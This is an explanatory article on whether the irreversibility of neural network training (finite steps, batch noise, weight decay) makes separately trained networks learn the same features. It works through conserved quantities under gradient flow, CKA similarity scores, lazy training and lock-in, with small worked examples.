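# Irreversibility of training and universality across neural networks

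## Gradient flow, irreversibility and universality explained

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers randomly at first, then adjusts them until the function does some task well, such as naming the animal in a photograph. Two networks that start from different random values and train on the same photographs usually end up about equally accurate, but they may work differently inside. One may have a part that responds to floppy ears and a part that responds to fur, while the other tells dogs from cats by properties nobody has a word for. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to. If two networks learn the same function, when do they also learn the same features?

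Liu Ziyin, a physicist at MIT, gave a talk on 27 February 2026 at David Bau's laboratory, which studies the insides of neural networks. A listener asked whether deep learning would stop working if people could train by gradient flow, an idealised form of training in infinitely small, noiseless steps. According to the lab's transcript, Ziyin replied that such training usually works, but that the network keeps a lot of information about its initialisation (the random values it started from) and learns things that are hard to interpret and to compare with other networks. Real training takes finite steps on random samples of the data, and nobody can run it exactly backwards. Ziyin said this irreversibility "definitely gives you some sense of universality", but did not know whether it also improves performance.

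The remark was an aside in a question session and no experiment accompanied it, but there is an argument for it. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) reason that a network cannot be universal while it still carries information about its starting point, since other networks started elsewhere, so something has to erase that information first. They offer the conclusion as a hypothesis: "Irreversibility enables universal representation learning." This is weaker than saying that irreversibility guarantees universality, because a network can lose nearly all information about its start and still retain the effect of one early chance event that leads it to a different solution from a similar network.

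### How training moves the weights

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, and $\theta$ stands for all of them together. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. A seed is the number from which a computer generates the initialisation and the other random choices of a run, such as the order of the data. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the other way. Gradient flow does this continuously:

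$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

Computers cannot move continuously, and computing the exact gradient over a large dataset for every small movement would cost far too much. Practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its relatives:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{B_t}(\theta_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch, a small random sample of the data drawn for step $t$, and $L_{B_t}$ is the average loss on that sample. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. As $\eta$ shrinks and the number of steps grows to match, the path of SGD approaches that of gradient flow. Many training runs also use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In its simplest form, it adds $\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\gamma$ is a small constant, so each step also shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

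The lecture slides *Universal Phenomena, Irreversibility, and Thermodynamics in Deep Representation Learning* (Ziyin, 2025) illustrate irreversibility with a single weight $\theta$ and loss $\theta^2/2$, whose gradient is $\theta$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives $\theta_1 = (1-\eta)\theta_0$. Trying to undo it with a step at learning rate $-\eta$ gives $\theta_1 + \eta\theta_1 = (1-\eta^2)\theta_0$, which differs slightly from $\theta_0$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\theta_0 = 1$, the weight goes to 0.9 and returns to 0.99. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the error per step a hundred times smaller, while covering the same distance takes only ten times as many steps. The total error therefore vanishes as the learning rate approaches zero, so gradient flow, which is this limit, is reversible.

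That round-trip miss is one way to measure irreversibility. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) prove in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* that, to leading order in the learning rate, it agrees with three other measures, including the entropy production that physicists use for heat engines and chemical reactions.

Training forgets where a weight started only when weights that started at different values become too close to tell apart. Failing to retrace a step is not enough, because anyone who knows that the weight came back to 0.99 and that the learning rate was 0.1 can calculate that it started at 1.

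### Different weights, same function

A network can compute the same function with different weights. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. Two examples are enough for most of what follows.

The first is swapping two neurons. A simple hidden layer computes a sum, $\sum_i u_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$, in which neuron $i$ has input weights $w_i$ and output weight $u_i$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Exchanging both sets of weights between neurons 1 and 2 reorders the terms without changing the sum. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

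The second is rescaling one neuron. If $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, then doubling the neuron's input weights and halving its output weight cancel out. For example, an input weight of 1 with an output weight of 6 gives $6x$ for any positive $x$, and so does 2 with 3. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so the equivalent settings form a continuous curve along which the loss is constant.

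The gradient has no component along such a valley. The network's final position in the valley depends on its initial weights, because each continuous symmetry of this kind has a conserved quantity, a function of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow. For ReLU networks, according to *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025), the full weights at any moment of gradient flow can be recovered from the initialisation and a reduced description of the network. SGD does drift along the valley, because finite steps and batch noise act like an extra penalty on squared gradients (the entropic term), which varies along the valley.

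The two symmetries affect features differently. Swapping neurons only reorders the features, and Ziyin and colleagues prove that the entropic term leaves symmetries of this sort intact. Even a thoroughly irreversible run therefore keeps some information about its start, namely which neuron learned which feature. This is a harmless exception to the claim that a universal state contains no such information. Rescaling matters more because it changes the distances between inputs in a layer's representation. If one neuron's output becomes ten times larger than its neighbours', the next layer can compensate perfectly, but inputs that differ in that one feature are now much further apart in the layer than before.

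### What "universal" can mean

Researchers had suggested before 2020 that separately trained networks learn the same features, an idea sometimes called "convergent learning". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying single neurons in vision networks and proposed three deliberately speculative claims in *Zoom In* (2020). The third claim, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their best examples were curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other. They found both in four networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but called this evidence anecdotal.

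According to the essay, if the universality claim holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on every new model. If the claim is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah goes further than the essay, describing different models as "literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together".

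People use "universality" for at least four claims.

The weakest form of universality is that two networks compute the same function, giving the same output for every input. Experiments usually check only that the accuracies match, which is weaker still because two networks that each get 98% of images right may get different images wrong.

A stronger claim is that they have the same representation up to rotation. A layer's representation is the set of activations it produces for some collection of inputs. Two layers $h_A$ and $h_B$ agree in this sense if, for every pair of inputs,

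$$h_A(x_1)^\top h_A(x_2) = h_B(x_1)^\top h_B(x_2)$$

so that both layers put the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. Perfect alignment, as Ziyin and colleagues prove it for linear networks, allows an overall change of scale as well as a rotation. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models are converging on a shared way of representing the world, is a claim at this level.

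Another claim is that individual features match, so that each neuron or direction in one network has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same property. Rotation shows how this differs from the previous claim. If a layer has one neuron for curves and one for fur, rotating its activations by 45 degrees preserves all the distances between inputs, but each neuron then responds to a blend of curves and fur, and neither matches a neuron in the original. If features are directions rather than neurons, they still match, because an exact rotation carries every direction to a counterpart with identical responses. Real networks never align exactly, so whether their features match remains an open question. Olah and colleagues also point out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for whole dog bodies may respond to nearly the same photographs and still be different features.

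The last claim is that the networks run the same algorithm, meaning their features connect in the same way and compute the same intermediate steps. To show this, a researcher would have to find matching features in several successive layers of both models, and the same pattern of weights connecting those features.

These four claims don't quite form a ladder in which each includes the ones below. Two networks that differ only by rescaled neurons have identical functions and the same feature in every neuron, but still fail the test for the same representation. Neither of the first two claims implies the other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can have the same function with different representations, and similar representations with different functions. It also finds that networks robust to noise in their weights have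 much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task. This fits Ziyin's picture, in which noise narrows the choice, though robustness to noise in the weights differs from training with noisy gradients.

### Two instruments

Most comparisons of whole representations use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to neural networks. Show the same $n$ inputs to both networks. Let $X$ be the table of activations from one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the table from the other. Subtract from each column its average. In its usual linear form, the score is

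$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent reading is easier to picture. Each network gives a table of how similar every input is to every other input, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scale.

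CKA changes when single neurons are rescaled. Suppose a layer has one neuron for curves and one for fur, and their activations on four images are (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). After centring, every entry is plus or minus 1. If the curve neuron's activations are multiplied by ten and the next layer compensates, the function stays exactly the same. But the CKA between the original and rescaled layers has a numerator of $40^2 + 4^2 = 1616$ and a denominator of about 2263, which gives 0.71. Multiplying by a million instead would hardly lower the score any further, so 0.71 does not mean that the layers are "71% the same".

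Some older measures ignore every invertible linear change, including such stretching. Kornblith and colleagues object that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, these measures generally give the same score to any two representations. They are also unsuitable here because irreversible training may remove a linear network's freedom to stretch one layer and compensate in the next, and a measure that ignores stretching could not detect whether this had happened. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so two networks can score close to 1 and still differ in many rare features.

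To compare features one by one, researchers need a way to list them, and neurons make a poor list. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Language models are worse. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internal structure of such models, suggests that they have many more features than neurons, packed together in what researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for unpacking them. It is a small extra network that learns a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, usually far more of them than the layer has neurons, and rewrites each activation vector $h$ as

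$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

with a fixed offset $b$ and with nearly all the coefficients $f_i$ equal to zero. Its training penalises two things, errors in the reconstruction and the use of too many entries. With luck each surviving entry responds to a single recognisable property, and researchers can then look for the same entry in another model's dictionary. The autoencoder itself starts from random weights, however, so when two dictionaries disagree, the difference may lie in the autoencoders and not in the models.

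### Erasing the start and locking in a choice

The single weight discussed earlier, with loss $\theta^2/2$, has one minimum, at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.9. Two runs that start at 1 and −3 reach about 0.00003 and −0.00008 after 100 steps. For practical purposes, training has erased the starting point, since many different starts lead to the same end.

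Gradient flow also erases the starting point. Its solution here is $\theta(t) = \theta(0)e^{-t}$, which is reversible in principle, but recovering the initial weight requires knowing the final weight to impractically many decimal places. So where the loss has a single lowest point, the erasure doesn't come from finite steps or noise. They matter where the loss has a level valley, as it does under rescaling, because gradient flow never brings different starting points together along the valley.

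The loss $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$ has two minima, at −1 and +1, with a hill between them at zero. Runs that start at 0.5 and 1.5 both finish at +1, and near that point each step removes about a fifth of the remaining distance. Runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are almost identical at first, but near the top of the hill each step multiplies the distance from zero by about 1.1, and the runs finish at +1 and −1. The same run therefore erases how far from zero the weight started and preserves which side it started on. This preservation, which magnifies a small initial difference between runs, is called lock-in.

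The effect of noise depends on when it occurs. If a random batch shifts the weight by −0.02 at the first step, 0.01 becomes −0.01 and training ends in a different minimum. The same shift at +1 has almost disappeared twenty steps later. Returning to the other minimum would take enough noise to carry the weight over the hill, so training is only ever irreversible at a given level of noise.

Researchers who study this second effect call it path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defines this as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Ziyin's theory doesn't rule it out. Ziyin's slides open with classic experiments in which kittens that had one eye covered just after birth never developed vision in that eye, while adult cats given the same treatment were unaffected. These experiments illustrate irreversibility as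 lock-in, though the lecture goes on to attribute universality to irreversibility.

Lock-in undermines universality only if the solutions that training can reach have different features. If −1 and +1 stand for two networks that differ only by swapped neurons, the networks have the same features, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches.

Both effects occur when neurons merge. In the talk at the Bau Lab, Ziyin described a result showing that neurons that start far apart stay apart when the learning rate is small, but can merge when it is large and then cannot separate. They cannot separate because two neurons with identical input and output weights receive identical gradients from every batch, so they move together from then on. The merger erases whatever distinguished them and permanently leaves the network with one fewer distinct neuron.

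Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, looked for traces of training history in small image classifiers. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, the accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, at 97% or better. The representations matched less closely, with CKA averaging 0.139 below 1 over two layers. In a longer run with five pairs, this gap grew from 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates to 0.190 after 50,000.

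The partners that matched in accuracy still disagreed on about 3% of test images, so they had not learned quite the same function. The result also doesn't settle whether they sat in separate minima or at different points of one valley along which SGD drifts very slowly. Mutlu trained without weight decay, which might have helped bring them together. A further test gave a hint of true lock-in. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient and may never recover. When Mutlu replaced ReLU with a variant that always lets some gradient through, the gap after 50,000 updates was smaller in all five pairs, averaging 0.115 instead of 0.155, but with so few pairs the difference was not statistically significant.

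## What gradient flow preserves from the starting weights

Mutlu's networks were trained with SGD, where finite steps, batch noise and dead neurons all act at once, so it is hard to tell which of them kept or removed the traces of earlier training. Under gradient flow, a few lines of algebra are enough to work out exactly what a tiny network retains from its starting weights, and mathematicians have extended the result to many of the layers in modern networks.

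### The simplest conserved quantity

The smallest network with a hidden layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $u$, which gives the hidden activation $ux$, and then multiplies that by a second weight $v$. The output is $uvx$. The loss depends on the weights only through their product $p = uv$, so call it $L(p)$, with slope $L'(p)$. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves the weights at the rates

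$$\frac{du}{dt} = -L'(p)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -L'(p)\,u$$

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other one. Their squares therefore change at the same rate:

$$\frac{d(u^2)}{dt} = 2u\frac{du}{dt} = -2L'(p)\,uv = 2v\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{d(v^2)}{dt}$$

So $u^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training. The data and the loss enter only through $L'(p)$, which cancels, so the law holds for every dataset and every differentiable loss.

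Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) use this model as their first example in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*. They compare the general pattern to Noether's theorem, which links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities in physics. The symmetry here is the rescaling of a neuron.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Suppose a network has two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean zero and variance 1. Each input has its own channel, a pair of weights $(u, v)$. The task is to reproduce both inputs, so each channel must reach $uv = 1$. Networks A and B differ only in the starting weights of their first channel.

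| Channel | Start $(u, v)$ | $u^2 - v^2$ | End $(u, v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (2, 0.1) | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) |
| A, second | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| B, both | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1, 1) |

The end points follow from two equations, $uv = 1$ and $u^2 - v^2 = c$, where $c$ is the value of $u^2 - v^2$ at the start. Together they give $u^2 = (c + \sqrt{c^2+4})/2$. For A's first channel, $c = 4 - 0.01 = 3.99$, so $u^2$ is about 4.23.

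Both networks now return their inputs unchanged. In A's hidden layer, the first activation is about twice as large as the second, while in B's the two are the same size. For independent inputs, CKA depends only on the variances of the hidden activations, which are 4.23 and 1 in A and 1 and 1 in B. The numerator is $4.23 + 1 = 5.23$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{4.23^2 + 1}\times\sqrt{2} \approx 6.15$, so the CKA score is about 0.85.

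The gap can be much wider. Suppose network C starts at (2, 0.1) in its first channel and (0.1, 2) in its second, and network D starts with the two channels swapped. C ends with hidden variances of 4.23 and 0.24, and D with 0.24 and 4.23. The CKA between them is about 0.11, even though they also compute the same function.

In all four networks, each hidden neuron still responds to exactly one input. This depends on the separate channels and does not hold in ordinary layers, where every neuron receives every input.

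### Which differences vanish and which persist

In the $(u, v)$ plane, the curves of constant $u^2 - v^2$ are hyperbolas. The solutions $uv = 1$ form another hyperbola, which crosses these curves at right angles. Each run follows the curve it starts on and stops where that curve meets the solutions.

A run from (2.5, 1.503) lies on the same curve as A's first channel because $u^2 - v^2$ is again 3.99. Its product starts at about 3.76, far above the target, whereas A's started far below it at 0.2, yet both runs end at (2.06, 0.49). Gradient flow erases differences between starting weights in the directions that change the loss, but preserves differences along the set of equally good solutions.

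Gradient flow remains reversible over any finite time. Where the gradient varies smoothly, a standard theorem on differential equations guarantees exactly one path through each point, so two runs from different starting points can never meet. ReLU networks fail this smoothness condition wherever a training input sits exactly on a neuron's threshold. The starting points on a curve all arrive at a single point only in the limit of infinite time.

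Rounding hides a run's starting point along the curve much sooner. If the loss is $(p-1)^2/2$, the distance from A's first channel to the solution eventually shrinks by a factor of about 87 per unit of time, so after roughly nine units the remaining distance is smaller than double-precision rounding error. The value 3.99 could still be computed from the final weights.

### Whole layers

The law carries over to matrices. Let $W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$ be the weights of two consecutive linear layers, and let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to their product $W_{i+1}W_i$. Gradient flow gives

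$$\frac{dW_{i+1}}{dt} = -G\,W_i^\top, \qquad \frac{dW_i}{dt} = -W_{i+1}^\top G$$

and differentiating either $W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1}$ or $W_i W_i^\top$ produces the same matrix, $-(W_{i+1}^\top G W_i^\top + W_i G^\top W_{i+1})$. Hence

$$W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1} - W_i W_i^\top = \text{constant}$$

Researchers already knew that gradient flow preserves this matrix in fully linear networks. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that having two neighbouring layers with no nonlinearity between them is enough. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one neuron's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. The off-diagonal entries relate pairs of neurons.

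With ReLU in between, the diagonal entries still stay constant, as Du and colleagues proved, so that for every hidden neuron

$$\lVert w^{\text{in}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w^{\text{out}}\rVert^2 = \text{constant}$$

The entries for pairs are generally not conserved, because ReLU allows a neuron to be rescaled but not blended with its neighbours. But Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, found that the entry for a pair is conserved when both neurons have the same connections and switch on for exactly the same training examples. They also extended the single-neuron law to feedforward ReLU networks of any shape, as long as no weight changes sign.

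The matrix law matters for representations because a linear network's hidden activations can change while its function stays the same. Multiplying $W_i$ on the left by any invertible matrix $T$ and $W_{i+1}$ on the right by $T^{-1}$ preserves the function but changes the hidden activations from $h$ to $Th$. The similarity of two inputs then changes from $h(x_1)^\top h(x_2)$ to $h(x_1)^\top T^\top T\,h(x_2)$. This generally ruins perfect alignment unless $T$ is a rotation, perhaps with an overall rescaling. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, conclude that almost all the best solutions of a deep linear network are misaligned with one another, so they find it remarkable that the solutions favoured by SGD's entropic term align.

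Gradient flow can produce alignment too, if the networks start in the right place. Suppose a two-layer linear network starts balanced, with $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1 W_1^\top$. The law keeps it balanced. If $P = W_2W_1$ is the function it ends with, then

$$P^\top P = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top (W_1 W_1^\top) W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^2$$

The matrix $W_1^\top W_1$ determines how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer, and in a balanced network it is the square root of $P^\top P$. Any two balanced networks with the same function therefore have the same hidden representation up to rotation, and this does not require noise or finite step sizes.

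Exact balance is a special case, but small starting weights are nearly balanced. Du and colleagues point out that if all the weights are small, the differences between layers are also small, and gradient flow keeps them small. If A's starting weights are made a hundred times smaller, its first channel begins at (0.02, 0.001), where $u^2 - v^2$ is about 0.0004. It ends at (1.0001, 0.9999), and the CKA with B is practically 1. Training starts more slowly because each weight's gradient is small when the other weight is small, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the weights are shrunk.

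This is a gap in the argument that universality needs irreversible training. The imbalance between the layers was almost zero from the start because the initialisation was small, not because gradient flow erased it.

### How many quantities survive

The square of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so a useful count includes only independent laws. Marcotte and colleagues count laws as independent when their gradients are linearly independent, and consider only laws that hold for every dataset. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network without biases has no independent laws beyond the known ones, one for each hidden neuron. A two-layer linear network with $r$ hidden neurons normally has $r(r+1)/2$ independent laws.

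A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights. Gradient flow conserves 100 quantities if the hidden neurons are ReLUs and 5,050 if they are linear. The linear layer has $r^2 = 10{,}000$ independent ways of mixing its $r = 100$ neurons, but 4,950 of these are rotations, which don't affect perfect alignment. For deeper networks, Marcotte and colleagues checked small cases numerically and found no further conservation laws.

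Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, extended the count of conservation laws to ResNets and transformers. In a ResNet, a skip connection adds each block's input to its output. This doesn't change the block's laws, because $x + g(x)$ and $g(x)$ have the same derivatives with respect to the block's weights. A convolutional block has one law for each hidden channel. The final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, has one law for each of its inputs, because adding the same number to every class's weight for that input doesn't change the probabilities.

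Some conservation laws do disappear in these designs. Scaling up an output weight in one block can't be offset by scaling down an input weight in the next, because the skip connection carries an unscaled copy of the signal past them. Marcotte and colleagues proved for one class of ResNets that no law involves only those two sets of weights. The laws also depend on the optimiser. For a simplified, continuous-time version of Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, they found numerically that two-layer linear networks had no conserved quantities except when each layer had a single weight, in which case $|u| - |v|$ stays constant.

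Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) give the most recent list of conservation laws in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*. Networks with one hidden layer of GELU or SiLU neurons, which replace ReLU's corner with a smooth curve, have only trivial laws. Doubling the input to one of these neurons doesn't exactly double its output, as it would with ReLU, so these networks have no rescaling symmetry. SwiGLU, a gated design used in many language models, multiplies a SiLU branch by a linear one, and the linear branch restores one law for each hidden unit.

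Attention layers, which transformers use to move information between words, conserve many more quantities. Each attention head compares words through the product of a query matrix $Q$ and a key matrix $K$, and Tran and colleagues proved that $Q^\top Q - K^\top K$ stays constant in every head. For a head of width 128, this normally gives 8,256 conserved numbers. Many current models also rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on a word's position. These rotations are incompatible with most ways of mixing the two matrices, so only 64 of the 8,256 conservation laws remain in these models. The method does not yet cover layer normalisation or deep stacks of layers, so there is still no list of conserved quantities for a complete language model.

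The final weights of a GELU network still depend on its starting weights, even though it has no conserved quantities. Suppose the network with 79,400 weights has to fit 1,000 images exactly, with ten outputs each. That makes 10,000 equations, which would typically leave about 69,400 directions in which the weights can move without raising the training loss. Rescaling accounts for at most 100 of them. Moving in most of the others changes the network's outputs on new images. Which solution gradient flow reaches depends on where it started, though no simple formula describes how. Conserved quantities capture only the part of this dependence that can be written down for every dataset at once, and the rest may well be larger.

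### Solutions that training cannot reach

Conserved quantities can also prevent a network from reaching some solutions. As Tran and colleagues note, the condition $u^2 - v^2 = c$ generally describes two separate curves, and a continuous path cannot cross from one to the other. This is not a problem in the two-weight network, because both curves contain a point with $uv = 1$.

This conservation law can do harm in a ReLU network with a single output. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, consider a hidden neuron whose outgoing weight starts out larger in size than the norm of its incoming weights. If the conserved difference of squares is −0.1, then $(w^{\text{out}})^2 = \lVert w^{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + 0.1$ throughout training. The outgoing weight can never be smaller than about 0.32 in size, so it can't pass through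 zero and change sign, and a neuron that starts by pushing the output up can never learn to push it down.

Each locked neuron of this kind doubles the number of separate pieces in the space that gradient flow can explore, so ten of them make 1,024 pieces. Most are copies of one another with the neurons reordered. Nurisso and colleagues prove that after allowing for reordering and rescaling, only 11 remain, one for each possible number of locked neurons with a positive outgoing weight.

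They tested this by training a network with two hidden neurons on the function $-(x_1 + x_2)$, with inputs between 0 and 1. The target is never positive, so at least one outgoing weight has to be negative. Training failed when both neurons started locked with positive outgoing weights, but when they unlocked one neuron, its outgoing weight changed sign and the network learned the function. They used a learning rate of 0.01, small enough that the conserved quantities drifted by less than one per cent.

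A second experiment used a standard breast cancer dataset and networks of two to nine hidden neurons, with 100 initialisations for each setting. The average test loss depended on the number of unlocked neurons, not their fraction of the layer, and fell as that number rose.

Wide networks with ordinary initialisations should rarely meet this problem, as Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge. Under the common Kaiming initialisation, the squares of a neuron's incoming weights add up to about 2, regardless of the number of inputs. Its single outgoing weight has an average square of 2 divided by the number of hidden neurons. In a layer of 100, that weight would have to start about ten standard deviations from zero to lock the neuron. The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer. Within those limits, it shows that gradient flow can produce a kind of lock-in without any noise, which may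 make two networks compute the same function from different parts.

### Whether the features change at all

So far the starting weights have decided where a network ends up. They also decide how it gets there, and whether its hidden layer learns anything on the way. In the two-weight network, the product moves at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -(u^2+v^2)\,L'(p) = -\sqrt{c^2 + 4p^2}\;L'(p)$$

where $c$ is again the conserved $u^2 - v^2$. A's first channel, with $c = 3.99$, starts out responding to the same slope about eight times as strongly as B's. Marcotte and colleagues derive a similar formula for a neuron with many weights on one side. In both cases the imbalance stays in the equation of motion for good.

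When $c$ is much larger than $p$, the square root hardly changes during training, and the network learns at a fixed rate, like a linear model. A channel that starts at (10, 0) ends at about (10.0005, 0.1), so it learns the task while its hidden activation changes by 0.005 per cent.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training: the whole run stays close to that of a model that depends linearly on its weights, the straight-line approximation to the network at its starting point. For squared error they give a condition that guarantees it. If $h(w_0)$ is the output at the start, $y^*$ the target, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, training is lazy when

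$$\kappa = \lVert h(w_0) - y^* \rVert\;\frac{\lVert D^2h(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Dh(w_0)\rVert^2} \ll 1$$

Roughly, the output must be able to reach its target before the weights move far enough to change the derivatives. For the two-weight network, $\kappa$ is $|uv - 1|/(u^2 + v^2)$, which equals 0.01 for the channel that starts at (10, 0), 0.2 for A's first channel and 1.5 for B's channels.

Scale therefore puts a network in this regime. Chizat and colleagues multiply the output of a model by a factor $\alpha$, with the output starting at zero, and prove that the weights move a distance proportional to $1/\alpha$ over a fixed training time. Larger starting weights have a similar effect in ReLU networks without biases, provided the initial output stays bounded. Extra width does too, unless the designer scales the output down in proportion to the number of neurons.

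In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to learn a function generated by three neurons. With small starting weights, the network's neurons turned until they pointed along the three true directions, while with large ones they barely moved. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in a version with 100 inputs, the test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation. Standard image networks also performed worse when the researchers pushed them into the lazy regime, and they doubt that lazy training explains the successes of deep learning.

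The balance between layers matters as well as the overall scale. *Get rich quick* (2024) gives exact solutions for a small model that can move between lazy training and its opposite, called rich or feature learning. Linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced starts, but in nonlinear networks an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning. The equations above suggest why. The gradient on an incoming weight contains the outgoing weight as a factor, so large outgoing weights make the incoming ones change quickly. This has little effect in a linear network, but in a ReLU network it changes which inputs activate each neuron. The paper's experiments link these unbalanced starts to more interpretable early layers in image networks and to faster "grokking" in modular arithmetic, where a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly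 begins to get new ones right.

Nurisso and colleagues found that, under gradient flow in a network with one output, a neuron whose outgoing weight is larger than its incoming ones cannot change the sign of that outgoing weight. The same imbalance that can help a neuron find a good feature can therefore prevent it from using that feature with the opposite sign.

A lazy network might seem the clearest case of one that cannot be universal, since its neurons keep their random initial features almost untouched. Neuron by neuron that is right. But consider the average over a hidden layer with $m$ random neurons,

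$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma(w_i\cdot x_1)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x_2)$$

which measures how similar the layer makes two inputs. As $m$ grows, this average settles on a value that depends on the distribution of the random weights and not on the particular draw. Two very wide lazy networks with different seeds can therefore reach a CKA close to 1 with each other, having learned almost no features and forgotten almost nothing about their starting weights. A high score between trained networks means little until someone has measured what untrained networks of the same width would get.

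## How finite steps, noise and weight decay erase the starting weights

Under gradient flow, the first channel of network A keeps its imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ at 3.99 however long it trains. SGD takes finite steps on random batches, and the algebra for one step is just as short. Let $g$ be the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product $uv$. One step gives

$$u' = u - \eta g v, \qquad v' = v - \eta g u$$

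Squaring both and subtracting cancels the terms in $uv$, as it did under gradient flow, but the squares of the steps remain:

$$u'^2 - v'^2 = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)(u^2 - v^2)$$

This identity holds exactly for every batch. As long as $\eta|g|$ is below 1, every step with a non-zero gradient shrinks the imbalance. Gradient flow would move the weights along a hyperbola, but a finite step moves them along a tangent to it, which lies on the side nearer to balance.

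### The pace of erasure

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $g^2$ averaging 1, each step removes one ten-thousandth of the imbalance, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. With $\eta = 0.001$, each step removes one millionth and halving takes about 690,000 steps.

Learning is much faster. Near A's solution, the error in $uv$ shrinks to about a third of its size every 22 steps at the larger learning rate and every 220 at the smaller. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore makes learning ten times longer and erasure a hundred times longer. If A goes on training at 0.01 after it has learned the task, its hidden layer slowly comes to match B's (the figures ignore the jitter that noise adds to the weights):

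| Further steps | Imbalance in A | CKA with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| 6,900 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 20,800 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Erasure stops if the gradients vanish on every sample. If the target is the input plus random noise of variance 1, the network at $uv = 1$ still has an error on almost every example, although the errors average to zero, and $g^2$ averages 1. Without the noise, the network fits every example and $g$ is zero. Full-batch training on the noiseless task at $\eta = 0.01$ removes less than 0.1% of A's imbalance before reaching the solution, and the rest remains permanently.

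Larger batches have a similar effect because they average out the noise. At the solution, a batch of 100 examples has a $g^2$ of about 0.01, and halving takes 690,000 steps again. Mutlu's longest run, on digits that the networks already classified well, may have had too few shared updates (50,000) for this kind of erasure.

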